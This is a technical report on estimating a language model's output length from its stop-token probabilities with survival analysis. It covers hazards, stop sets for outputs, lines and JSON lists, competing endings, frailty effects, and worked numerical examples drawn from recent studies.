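# Estimating how long a language model's output will be from its stop-token probabilities

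## How a language model stops, and what a hazard is

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and at every step it assigns some probability to ending the text there. Anyone who runs the model can read that probability, so in principle they can estimate how long the output is likely to be without waiting for many outputs to finish. The tools for this come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before some event ends them. *Survival Models*, a chapter in the documentation of the statistical programming language Stan, gives the example of a data centre that watches its solid-state drives for two years, by which time some have failed and others still work. With a language model, the thing that lasts is a piece of text, which may be a whole output, a single line or a list.

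### Tokens, sampling and the token that ends the text

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break, and a model's full set of tokens is its vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model uses the prompt and any text already following it to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. These next-token probabilities add up to 1. A sampling program draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

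A language model's vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, or EOS, which stands for no text. The output ends when the program draws this token. Other tokens can mark the end of smaller units, as a line break does for a line. A stop token is any token that counts as the end of the unit being measured.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows what the EOS probability means. A model gives "The" a probability of 0.04 as the first word, "best" 0.13 after "The", and EOS 0.22 after "The best". The probability that the whole output is "The best" is 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144. Without the last factor, the product is 0.0052, which is the probability that the output begins with "The best", whether or not it continues. The EOS probability of 0.22 therefore means that 22% of the outputs that begin with "The best" end there.

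Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can give outputs of many lengths. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) took 300 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and ran each one 200 times through the model Qwen3-32B. For one prompt, the outputs averaged 1,946 tokens, with a standard deviation of 217. Two of the prompts gave the same 8-token answer every time.

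This variation comes from sampling. *How Much is Left?* (2026) points out that the spread is zero under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It also reports ten randomly sampled runs of Llama-3.1-8B on each of a set of school mathematics problems, where a run's length typically differed by about 35 tokens from the median of the other runs on the same problem. For a fixed prompt and sampling method, length is therefore a random variable, and the task is to estimate its distribution.

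### Hazard, survival and the mean length

Write Y for the step at which the stop token appears. (For a whole output, Y is one more than the number of visible tokens, because the stop token takes up a step of its own.) The hazard at step t is

h_t = P(Y = t | Y ≥ t),

where the bar means "given that". It is the chance that the output ends at step t, given that it has not ended before. This differs from P(Y = t), the chance of ending at step t as seen from the start. A newborn has a very small chance of dying at the age of exactly 100, but someone who has reached 100 has a large chance of dying within the year. The second number is the hazard.

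The model gives a stop probability for one particular text so far. The hazard at step t is the average of these stop probabilities over all the texts that could reach step t, weighted by how likely each text is.

To be still running at step t, an output has to get past every earlier step. That gives the survival function:

S_t = P(Y ≥ t) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(t−1)), with S_1 = 1.

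To have length exactly t, the output must reach step t and then end there:

P(Y = t) = S_t × h_t.

The product is valid even if the steps depend on one another, because each factor is already conditional on the output having survived the steps before it. The formula does need the true hazard at each step, averaged in the way just described.

Survival can be defined as the chance of lasting at least to time t or the chance of lasting beyond it. Stan uses the second definition, P(Y > t), and so does *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui, 2026), which applies the same formulas to models that draft all the positions of a text in parallel. The two definitions are equivalent in continuous time, but with tokens or list items they give curves that are one step apart, so it helps to check which one a piece of code uses. Continuous-time hazards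 are rates, which can be larger than 1, whereas the hazards here are probabilities.

The mean length has a convenient form. It is the sum of the survival function over all steps:

E[Y] = P(Y ≥ 1) + P(Y ≥ 2) + P(Y ≥ 3) + …

We can prove this by giving each step a 1 if an output reaches it and a 0 if it does not. An output with Y = 4 gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, which adds up to 4. For every output, the numbers add up to Y. The average of the numbers at step t over all outputs is the share of outputs that reach step t, which is P(Y ≥ t). So the average of Y is the sum of P(Y ≥ t) over all steps t.

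Shi and colleagues prove the identity this way and also give a formula for the variance. The first n odd numbers add up to n², so if the mark at step t is weighted by 2t − 1, the marks add up to Y². E[Y²] is therefore the sum of (2t − 1) × P(Y ≥ t) over all steps t, and subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance.

### A list of up to five items

Suppose a model is writing a shopping list, and the chance that the list ends after each of items 1 to 5, if it gets that far, is 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 1. Time is now counted in items, so Y is the number of items on the list. Assume that these chances do not depend on what the items are, so a list that starts with milk and one that starts with batteries are equally likely to end after the second item. This assumption does not hold for real models, and a later section examines what happens without it.

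| Item t | Chance of ending here, h_t | Chance of reaching item t, P(Y ≥ t) | Chance of exactly t items, P(Y = t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.108 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.432 | 0.432 |

No list ends after one item, so all of them reach item 2. 10% end there, which leaves 0.9 of all lists. Of those, 40% end after item 3, or 0.36 of all lists, which leaves 0.54. Of the remaining lists, 20% end after item 4, or 0.108 of all lists, and the other 0.432 end after item 5. The last column adds up to 1 because every list ends at one of these items.

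Adding up the third column gives the mean, 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.54 + 0.432 = 3.872 items. Multiplying each possible number of items by its probability and adding the results gives the same mean, 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.36 + 4 × 0.108 + 5 × 0.432 = 3.872. The formula for the spread gives a standard deviation of about 1.08 items.

Even in this small example, individual hazards are a poor guide to list length. The hazard at item 4 is twice the hazard at item 2, but four-item lists are only slightly more common than two-item lists, because only about half of all lists reach a fourth item. Similarly, the hazard of 0.4 at item 3 doesn't mean that lists usually end there, since 54% of them continue past it.

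### Constant, rising and falling hazards

The simplest hazard is constant. If every step has the same chance p of stopping, the length follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses up to the first head. The mean is 1/p and the standard deviation is √(1 − p)/p, which is almost equal to the mean when p is small. With p = 0.01, the mean is 100 tokens and the standard deviation is 99.5. About one output in ten ends within 10 tokens, and about one in twenty runs past 300. A constant hazard is also memoryless, so an output that has already run for 500 tokens still has, on average, another 100 to go.

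If models worked like this, length would be close to unpredictable. A guess of the mean length would be off by about 74% of the mean on average, however much the guesser knew about the prompt.

When the hazard rises over time, few outputs stop early and few run very long, because the chance of stopping has grown large by then, so lengths cluster around a typical value. The Weibull distribution, a standard tool in survival analysis, has a hazard that grows as a power of time, and it illustrates how steep the rise must be to keep the spread small. When the hazard grows in proportion to time, the standard deviation is about 52% of the mean. To bring it down to 15%, the hazard has to grow roughly as the seventh power of time.

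Shi and colleagues measured about 15% on Qwen3-32B, which rules out a constant hazard for those prompts. The lengths for a given prompt came close to a bell curve, usually with a slightly longer tail toward long outputs. For the prompt with a mean of 1,946 tokens, the chance of stopping within a bin of about 97 tokens climbed from about 0 to about 1 over roughly 350 steps. The hazard at a single token can be much lower, because a 4.6% chance at each token makes a stop within 97 tokens 99% certain.

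*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026), a paper on how servers should order their requests, reports quite different measurements. They come from 1,000 prompts in another collection of chatbot conversations, with 100 outputs generated for each. The standard deviation of output length averaged 1.09 times the mean, and it exceeded the mean for 78.6% of the prompts. Spreads of this size are typical of a falling hazard, where an output becomes less likely to stop at the next step the longer it has run. The paper's explanation is that some texts have a much lower chance of stopping than others, so they make up a growing share of the outputs still running.

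It is unclear why the two results differ so much. The prompts were different, and differences in the models or sampling rules could also matter. When estimating lengths, it is safest to assume that no single hazard shape works as a default.

If a hazard falls fast enough, some outputs never end. With hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, every step has some chance of stopping, but the survival product (3/4) × (8/9) × (15/16) × … approaches one half, so half of all outputs would run forever. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) proves that an output is certain to end if the EOS probability at every step stays above the matching term of a series whose sum grows without limit. The lecture notes by Cotterell and colleagues give the full condition, which is that an output ends with probability 1 exactly when the hazard reaches 1 at some step or the hazards add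 up to infinity. In practice, a token limit censors very long outputs, leaving only a lower bound on their length, so *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) pairs each recorded length with a code for how the output ended.

### Why read lengths from probabilities

Generating many outputs and counting their tokens gives an estimate of length, but it discards information. At each step, a sampled output shows only whether it stopped, although the model also computed the probability of stopping. If the hazard at some step is 0.01, there is more than a one-in-three chance that none of a hundred outputs reaching that step will stop there. The stop probabilities from those same outputs still give an estimate of the hazard.

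The distribution can be computed exactly only for the shortest texts. Finding the chance that GPT-2 first produces a given token at the third step means checking about 2.5 billion possible two-token beginnings, and each further step multiplies that number by about 50,000. In practice, one samples some texts and reads the probabilities at each step. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, did this to estimate when a sentence that GPT-2 is writing will end, up to 30 steps ahead. For the same amount of computing, a sampling scheme suited to the question gave estimates with a sixth of the variance of plain sampling, so plain sampling would need about six times the computing to be as precise.

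A saving of that size is not guaranteed. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) reports a test on a related problem, estimating the expected number of times a given word occurs in GPT-2's output. On ordinary samples, replacing the counts with next-token probabilities lowered the variance by less than 1%. Using the probabilities removes the randomness of drawing the next token but not the randomness of the preceding text, which accounted for nearly all the variance in word counts. The saving for length estimates will depend on how much of the variance comes from each source, and on how one samples the texts.

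Long outputs are a second reason. They are rare but account for much of the total length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* measured outputs for 1,000 prompts and found that the longest 10% held 35.7% of all the tokens, and that the 99th percentile of length was on average almost eleven times the median. With 100 outputs per prompt, an estimate of the 99th percentile rests on one or two of them. The survival product can give the probability of much rarer lengths. At a constant hazard of 0.01, about one output in 23,000 reaches step 1,000. That fraction would be impractical to measure by sampling, but it is easy to calculate as 0.99^999. The calculation does require the hazards at those late steps, which few ordinary samples reach.

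Stop-token probabilities also show where a model nearly stopped, which the finished text does not reveal. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, end that working with a special end-of-thinking token. According to *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025), this token is often among the ten most probable candidates after the end of a sentence, but the model continues with a word such as "wait" or "but". *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes a method that uses these near-stops to decide when to end the reasoning. At each step, it compares the log-probability of the end-of-thinking token with that of the most probable token, and it ends the reasoning once the gap is small. The idea is that the gap narrows as the useful part of the reasoning ends.

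## Which tokens count as the end of an output, a line or a list

A stop probability is the sum of the probabilities of a set of tokens, called the stop set, so it depends on which tokens are in the set. Suppose a model has just written "Paris." in answer to a question about the capital of France, and it gives EOS a probability of 0.6, a line break 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. The chance that the output ends here is 0.6. The chance that the line ends here is 0.9, because the end of the output also ends the line. Using 0.9 to estimate the length of the output would give an estimate that is far too short.

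### Whole outputs and hidden reasoning

For a whole output, the stop set should contain exactly the tokens that make the sampling program halt. For a base model, which has only learned to continue text, this is usually just EOS. Chat models usually end a reply with an end-of-turn marker, and the model's settings may name a different end token from those of its tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). If the stop set omits the token the model uses, the stop probability stays near zero and the estimated length is enormous.

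To measure only the hidden reasoning that comes before an answer, the natural stop token is the end-of-thinking token. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, trained models to use this token sooner, once their answer had stopped changing. They write p for its probability after a given text. Any other token z then has probability

P(z) = (1 − p) × q(z),

where q(z) is the probability of z given that the reasoning continues. Ordinary training on example texts rewards a high P(z) for every token in the example, so each ordinary token also trains the model not to stop at that point.

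The end-of-thinking marker is a single token in Qwen3, but Nemotron, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, splits it into several. For Nemotron, Brown and colleagues trained only the first piece. To estimate length, one can multiply the probabilities of the pieces, or use the first piece's probability alone if the model rarely begins anything else with it.

A model may also write the marker twice. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied programs that insert the marker to cut reasoning short. With one such program, QwQ-32B later wrote a second marker in 34% of cases, averaged over five benchmarks, while Qwen3-14B did so in about 1%. The text before the second marker looked like more reasoning, with frequent uses of "Wait". No second marker appeared when the model ended its reasoning by itself, though Koh and colleagues made this comparison only for a 14-billion-parameter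 model on mathematics problems. The first marker is therefore a reasonable stop when no program has interrupted the reasoning. After a forced stop, the choice between the first and the last marker can change the measured length by thousands of tokens.

Some reasoning models can also skip the reasoning and answer directly, as Štulc and Drchal point out in *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026), a paper on making models mark up passages in a text. A program that waits for the closing marker would then treat the whole answer as reasoning. These outputs have a reasoning length of zero, so recording them as unfinished reasoning is a mistake.

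### Lines

A tokenizer may store a line break as its own token, and may also merge it with spaces, punctuation or a second line break. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) compares how well different models predict line breaks, using the same rule for every tokenizer. It counts any token whose text contains a line break as a newline, and adds up the probabilities of all such tokens to get the newline probability.

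The stop set for a line should contain EOS and every token with a line break, whether it has one or two, because any of these tokens ends the line. A single line break may just start a new line within a paragraph, so the stop set for a paragraph contains EOS and the tokens with two line breaks. The summed probability should also include the case where the model writes two single breaks in a row.

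### A study where the stop factor decides the answer

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number between 1 and N and calculated the probability of every possible answer instead of sampling answers. The study covers 18 families of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and values of N from 5 to 100. Its formula is

P(n) = sum over spellings v of n of [P(v | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, v)].

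The first factor is the probability that the model writes the number, and the second is the probability that it stops immediately afterwards. Like the EOS factor for "The best", the second factor distinguishes a finished "1" from outputs that continue to "17".

The stop factor mattered a great deal for Mistral-7B-Instruct. For numbers from 1 to 5, the model gave the digit 3 a probability of 0.797 when the program had already begun its reply with "Answer: ". But it almost never stopped after the number, so the total probability of a complete answer was below 0.00005. The digit's probability alone therefore greatly overstates how likely the model was to answer 3 and nothing else.

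Ansari's stop set contains EOS, the chat end markers in the model's vocabulary, a newline and a double newline. Ansari warns that the newlines may inflate the results for chat models, because a model that writes "7" and a line break may go on to explain its choice on the next line. The effect can also differ between numbers, which would distort the comparison between them. Ansari did not repeat the calculation without the newlines. Counting a newline as a stop is defensible for estimating which number the model picks, since the number is complete by then, but it would be a mistake for estimating the length of the output.

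A number can also be spelled in more than one way. A tokenizer usually has different tokens for "17" with and without a space in front, and Ansari adds their probabilities. The study leaves out unusual spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" where "17" is a single token, so each P(n) is a lower bound.

As a check, Ansari sampled 5,000 replies from one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The calculation gave a probability of 0.150 for a complete valid answer, and 0.144 of the samples were complete valid answers. Chance could easily explain the difference. But the check covers only one model and one prompt format, and it doesn't test whether the newlines belong in the stop set.

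The main finding was that training a model to follow instructions made its choices less random in all 15 pairs of models that Ansari could compare. One tuned model, gemma-3-4b, gave 17 a probability of almost exactly 1 when choosing a number from 1 to 30.

### Closing a JSON list

In JSON, a common text format for data, a list looks like `["milk", "eggs"]`. The list ends at the closing bracket, but tracking the probability of the token `]` usually fails because tokenizers merge the bracket with neighbouring characters. For the same reason, when Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026), in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*, restricted what a model could write between quotation marks, they had to allow for tokens that combine the end of the text, the closing quotation mark, a comma and a line break.

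Suppose a model has written `["milk", "eggs` and is about to choose the next token. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `"]` | 0.10 | the list ends |
| `"]` with a line break | 0.04 | the list ends |
| `",` | 0.50 | another item follows |
| `",` with a line break | 0.06 | another item follows |
| `"` | 0.20 | the item ends, and the next token decides |
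| any other token | 0.10 | the item continues |

After a lone quotation mark, suppose that `]` has a probability of 0.25, `]` with a line break 0.05 and a comma 0.70. The chance that the list ends after "eggs" is then

0.10 + 0.04 + 0.20 × (0.25 + 0.05) = 0.20.

The chance that another item follows is 0.50 + 0.06 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.70. The chance that the current item continues, as in "eggs (large)", is 0.10, which leaves 0.20 for the end of the list. Counting only the token `"]` would give 0.10, half the true chance that the list ends. The token `]` by itself doesn't end the list here, because a bracket inside open quotation marks is part of the item's text.

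Other lists need other tokens in the sum. If the list sits inside a larger JSON object, the model may close both at once with `"]}`, and if more data follows, it may write `"],`. In a list of lists, an inner bracket closes only the inner list, so the program must track how many brackets are open. *Certified Split Points for Parallel Lexing* (2026) notes that the JSON standard forbids unescaped line breaks inside quoted text, so a line break in a JSON list is only layout and does not end anything.

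The calculation for the lone quotation mark follows a general rule. The probability of a piece of text is the sum of the probabilities of the token sequences that spell it, and each sequence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Each sequence should be counted once, at the token that completes the text. The number of sequences can be infinite, and keeping only the most probable ones gives a lower bound with an unknown error. Snæbjarnarson, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), who study such sums in *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models*, instead sample which sequences to keep and reweight them so that the estimate is right on average.

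When a list ends with a closing bracket, one or two tokens are usually enough to tell whether it has ended. The total probability of the sequences that are still undecided puts an upper limit on the remaining error.

### Counting items instead of tokens

A list's length can be measured in tokens or in items, and each has its own hazard. The chance that the list ends at the next token is close to zero within an item and jumps when the item is complete. At token 20, some lists are in the middle of an item and others are at the end of one, so the hazard per token mixes near-zero chances with higher ones. The hazard per item avoids this because it compares lists only at the ends of items.

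As in the shopping list, the hazard at item k is the chance that a list ends there once it has got that far. For one particular text, that chance comes from two sums. Write e for the probability that the item ends here and the list ends with it, and c for the probability that the item ends here and another follows. The chance that the list ends at this boundary is then

e / (e + c).

In the JSON example, this is 0.20 / 0.90, or about 0.22. Dividing by 0.90 leaves out the cases where the second item isn't finished yet. The hazard at item 2 is the average of this chance over all the texts that could reach the end of a second item. Where tokens are fused, the program has to read the probabilities just before the token that ends the item, because that token may also determine whether the list continues.

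Each item in a bulleted list is on its own line and starts with a dash. In a list of ten items, the first nine newlines are each followed by another item, so a newline usually means that the list is continuing. To tell whether the list has ended, we have to look at what follows the newline.

Suppose a model has just written the line "- eggs", and its next token is a single line break with probability 0.85, a double line break with 0.09 or EOS with 0.04. The other 0.02 goes to tokens that continue the item. After a single line break, the model writes another dash 96% of the time, and otherwise it stops or begins ordinary text. After a double line break, it writes another dash 20% of the time, since some writers leave blank lines between bullets. The two sums are

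e = 0.04 + 0.85 × 0.04 + 0.09 × 0.80 = 0.146,

c = 0.85 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.20 = 0.834,

and the chance that the list ends here is 0.146 / 0.98, or about 0.149. If every item had the same hazard, the mean number of items would be 1 divided by the hazard. The next table compares the result with what simpler stop sets would give.

| What counts as the end of the list | Hazard per item | Mean number of items |
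|---|---|---|
| Any line break, or EOS | 1 | 1 |
| A double line break, or EOS | 0.133 | 7.5 |
| EOS only | 0.041 | 24.5 |
| No dash after the line break, or EOS | 0.149 | 6.7 |

Treating a double line break as the end of a list gives nearly the right answer in this example because two errors partly cancel. It misses lists that end at a single line break, and it ends lists too early when they have blank lines between items. It would fail completely for a model that always puts blank lines between items. The sums should also include fused tokens, such as a full stop joined to a line break when the items are sentences. If a list has indented dashes, anyone counting them should decide beforehand whether sub-items count as items.

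One can estimate a list's length in tokens by multiplying the mean number of items by the mean number of tokens per item. This works if item length is unrelated to the number of items. If longer lists tend to have shorter items, the product will be too high, and it is better to count the tokens in each list directly.

### When several endings compete

A list can stop growing in more than one way. The model may close it properly, the whole output may stop with the list unfinished, or the program may reach its token limit. Survival analysis calls these competing events, because whichever comes first prevents the others. Each ending j has its own hazard,

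h_t(j) = P(Y = t and the ending is j | Y ≥ t).

The hazards of the different endings add up to the total hazard h_t, and the survival function S_t uses this total. The chance that ending j comes first, and does so at step t, is

S_t × h_t(j).

Adding this up over all steps gives the chance that the text ends in way j.

Suppose that after each item, a list closes with probability 0.18, the output stops with the list unclosed with probability 0.02, and the list continues with probability 0.8. The program cuts off any list still running after ten items, which happens to 0.8^10, or 10.7%, of lists. The other 89.3% end before the cutoff. Closing is nine times as likely as stopping at every step, so 80.3% of all lists close properly and 8.9% stop unclosed.

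A common mistake is to calculate the chance of each ending as if the others did not exist. The chance of closing within ten items would then be 1 − 0.82^10, or 86.3%, and the chance of stopping unclosed would be 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, which add up to more than 100%. The 86.3% is actually the share of lists that would close within ten items if the output could never stop early and nothing else changed.

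The token limit counts as one more ending in a forecast of the length of the output the user will receive. Its hazard is 0 before the limit and 1 when the output reaches it. In an estimate of how long the model would write without the limit, reaching it counts as censoring instead.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* takes the second approach. It treats finishing with a correct answer and finishing with an incorrect one as competing events, and answers that reach the limit of 4,096 tokens as censored. Ten models each answered 2,787 competition mathematics problems ten times, giving 278,700 answers, of which 3.4% reached the limit. The models ran with their separate thinking mode off, so nearly all of the measured length is ordinary written working.

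One problem is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019^8 + 1, which is 97. One of Qwen3-8B's attempts reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. Another reached the wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens, and a third was still testing primes at token 4,096. Models differed widely in how their answers ended across the 1,387 problems the study kept for evaluation.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Mean tokens |
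|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.2% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 578 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 1,229 |
| Gemma4 31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 595 |

Nearly all of Qwen2.5 7B's failures were finished answers that were wrong, while most of Qwen3.5 9B's failures came from running out of tokens. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma4 31B wrote answers of almost the same average length, although one was wrong ten times as often as the other.

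In all ten models, the study's fitted hazard of finishing correctly rises early in an answer and then falls. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and in Gemma4 31B, the fitted hazard of finishing incorrectly eventually exceeds it, so an answer that has already run for a long time is more likely to finish wrong than right at its next step.

Stop probabilities alone could not have shown this, because correct and incorrect answers end with the same token, and its probability gives only the sum of the two hazards. The study separates them by fitting a statistical model to the problem texts, the recorded lengths and the results of an automatic answer checker, without using token probabilities. A closed list and an output that stops mid-list end with different tokens, so the language model's token probabilities can give both hazards directly.

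The changing hazards modestly improved the study's predictions. The error score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened, rose from 0.0910 to 0.0939 when the researchers held the hazards constant. It rose to 0.0973 when they kept the changing hazards but left out the information about the problem.

### When an interface returns only a few probabilities

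Computing any of these sums requires the probability of every token in the stop set. A program that runs an open-weight model can read the probabilities of all tokens. Ansari studied only open-weight models because closed models do not expose their full distributions. Some commercial interfaces return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step.

A short list still gives bounds. No missing token can be more probable than the least probable token on the list, and all the missing tokens together can have no more than the probability that the list leaves over. Suppose the listed tokens add up to 0.97, the smallest of them has a probability of 0.002, and EOS is not among them. The probability of EOS is then between 0 and 0.002. This uncertainty compounds over steps, so after 500 such steps in a row, the chance that the output has not ended could be anywhere from 37% to 100%.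 The bound at each step is looser for a stop set with many fused tokens, such as all the tokens that contain a line break, because together they could have the whole remaining 0.03.

The bounds are tightest where stopping is likely, because the stop token is then among the returned tokens. Returning only a few tokens is therefore more useful at the end of a list item than in the middle of a long output. Providers differ in how many tokens they return and whether EOS can be one of them, and these limits change over time, so it is worth checking the current documentation. If EOS is missing at most steps, counting the tokens in sampled outputs will give a more reliable length estimate.

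## Why the stop probabilities along one text do not give the length distribution

Once the stop set is right, a program can read a stop probability after every token of a text. The survival formula uses a hazard for each step, and a hazard is an average over many texts. Putting the stop probabilities from a single text into the formula therefore usually gives a result that is wrong, sometimes by a large factor.

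### How much each text counts

Write x for a text that is still running at step t, w(x) for the probability that the model writes x without stopping, and p(x) for the stop probability after x. Adding up over all such texts gives

P(Y ≥ t) = sum of w(x),

P(Y = t) = sum of w(x) × p(x).

The hazard is P(Y = t) divided by P(Y ≥ t), so

h_t = [sum of w(x) × p(x)] / [sum of w(x)].

The weight w(x) is the probability that the model generates the tokens of x without stopping earlier. If q is the probability of each token given that the text continues, w(x) is the product of all the q's times the product of (1 − p) over the earlier steps. Texts that were likely to stop early therefore get little weight at later steps, even if their wording is common.

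Shi and colleagues describe the hazard as random because the chance of stopping depends on the text sampled so far. In this report, that quantity is the stop probability, and the hazard is one fixed number for each step.

If all texts had the same stop probability at a given step, the weights would make no difference and any single text would give the hazard. The shopping list example in the first section relied on that assumption.

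### One word that decides between short and long

Suppose the first word of an answer commits the model to a short or a long style, with equal chance. The stop probability at every later step is 0.5 in the short style and 0.05 in the long style. After the first word, answers last 2 steps on average in the short style and 20 in the long style, so the true mean is 11 steps.

The stop probabilities along one text give a mean length of 2 or 20 steps, depending on the text. Averaging the two stop probabilities gives 0.275 at every step and a mean of 1/0.275, or about 3.6 steps. The correct hazard starts at 0.275 but changes at later steps.

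| Step t | Short answers still running | Long answers still running | Long answers' share of those running | Hazard h_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 50% | 0.275 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.475 | 66% | 0.205 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.451 | 78% | 0.148 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.429 | 87% | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.407 | 93% | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.315 | 99.7% | 0.051 |

At step 2, for example, short answers still running make up 0.250 of all outputs and long answers 0.475, so the hazard is (0.250 × 0.5 + 0.475 × 0.05) / 0.725 = 0.205. The hazard falls at every step because the short answers finish and leave the long ones behind, even though neither kind of answer becomes less likely to stop. Over all steps, the column for short answers adds up to 1 and the one for long answers to 10, which gives the mean of 11.

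The error is worse for long outputs. A constant hazard of 0.275 implies that 0.16% of answers run past 20 steps, but the true share is 18%, about a hundred times higher.

The right answer here is the average of the two mean lengths. Averaging the two stop probabilities first gives a mean that is too short. The mean length is 1/p, which grows very quickly as p gets small, so the long answers raise the mean length much more than they lower the average probability. The same error occurs whenever each text has a constant stop probability and these probabilities differ between texts.

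When stop probabilities change along the text, the error can go the other way. Suppose half of all texts finish a sentence at step 1 and the other half at step 2, and the stop probability is 0.5 at the end of a sentence and 0 elsewhere. Each text has one chance to stop, so half of them continue past both steps. The plain average stop probability is 0.25 at each step, which would imply that 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, continue past both. The correct hazard at step 2 is one third, because two thirds of the texts remaining after step 1 finish their sentence at step 2.

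### The frail leave first

Survival statisticians have known this effect for decades. *Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin, 1985) shows how a population of two groups can have a hazard that looks like neither group's. In one of its examples, people released from prison become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This could happen even if each person's risk stays constant, because high-risk people reoffend early and those who remain are mostly low-risk. If 80% of people have a hazard of 0.06 and the rest have a hazard of 0.01, the population's hazard starts at 0.05 and drops to about 0.014 after 75 units of time.

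Demographers call such hidden differences in risk "frailty". Frailty can make the overall hazard fall, but sometimes it only slows the rise. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, the hazard of each group rises about twentyfold over 75 years, while that of the population rises only about sixfold. The rising hazard that Shi and colleagues measured for one prompt on Qwen3-32B is also an average over many outputs, so the chance of stopping may climb much more abruptly within a single output.

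*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* explains long outputs with a frailty model. Each text has a single stop rate p, which the first few sampled tokens largely determine. The share of outputs that last more than n steps is then the average of (1 − p)^n over the distribution of rates. If the density of rates near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), that share shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α, which is much slower than the exponential decline that would occur if every text had the same stop rate.

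In the simplest case, stop rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so α is 1. The survival function, which is the average of (1 − p)^n, is then 1/(n + 1), and the hazards are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Every output ends eventually, but the mean length is infinite because the survival function sums to infinity. The average stop probability at the first step is 0.5, which would give a mean of 2 if it held at every step.

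The lengths in the study fit this account. A constant hazard would give an exponential distribution, which passed a standard test of fit for only 10.7% of the 1,000 prompts. The log-t distribution, which has a much heavier tail, passed for 93.1%. But lengths alone cannot show that frailty is the cause, since stop probabilities that fall as each text goes on could produce the same lengths. Assuming a single rate per text is also a simplification. In the paper's example of a JSON object, the chance of stopping stays near zero until the closing brace.

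Nobody can observe an individual prisoner's or patient's hazard, but a language model computes the stop probability for every text it writes, so researchers can check directly whether the probabilities fall within texts or differ between them.

### How much one token can change

As in the two-branch example, single words often mattered in an experiment with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had the model answer a question greedily. At each position in the answer, they then swapped in every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten, and sampled 30 continuations from each. Analysing one answer took about a million tokens, so they limited the study to 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

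One question asked about an actress. Most of the way through the first sentence of the model's response, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia" as the first name of an actress with a certain birthday, and after that almost all continuations gave Mia Sara as the answer. In a mathematics problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by".

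How often this happened depended on the task. A statistical test found at least one sudden change in 63% of problems about joining the last letters of names, 43% of MMLU exam questions, 27% of school mathematics problems, 7% of stories and none of the coin-flip puzzles. *Forking Fast* (2026), a follow-up on estimating these changes with fewer samples, reports that the distribution of answers changes smoothly at nearly all positions and jumps at a few.

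These experiments tracked which answer the model reached, and different answers can have the same length. Bigelow and colleagues use "hazard" to mean the chance of drawing a token that changes the answer, so their survival curves show how far the model gets before drawing such a token and cannot be used to estimate output length.

*Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured length directly in three small reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. These models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". The researchers forced the first token and let the models continue freely. The next table gives the mean number of reasoning tokens on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

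| Model | FOLIO, "First" | FOLIO, "Okay" | HumanEval, "First" | HumanEval, "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 291 | 1,679 | 2,910 | 3,717 |
| Qwen 7B | 283 | 926 | 1,622 | 2,797 |
| Llama 8B | 250 | 993 | 1,655 | 2,633 |

The results on the logic problems are close to the two-branch example, since one word makes the reasoning three to six times as long. The effect is smaller on programming problems. The study cut reasoning off at 8,192 tokens and counted unfinished texts as that long, so the means are somewhat too low wherever texts reached the limit.

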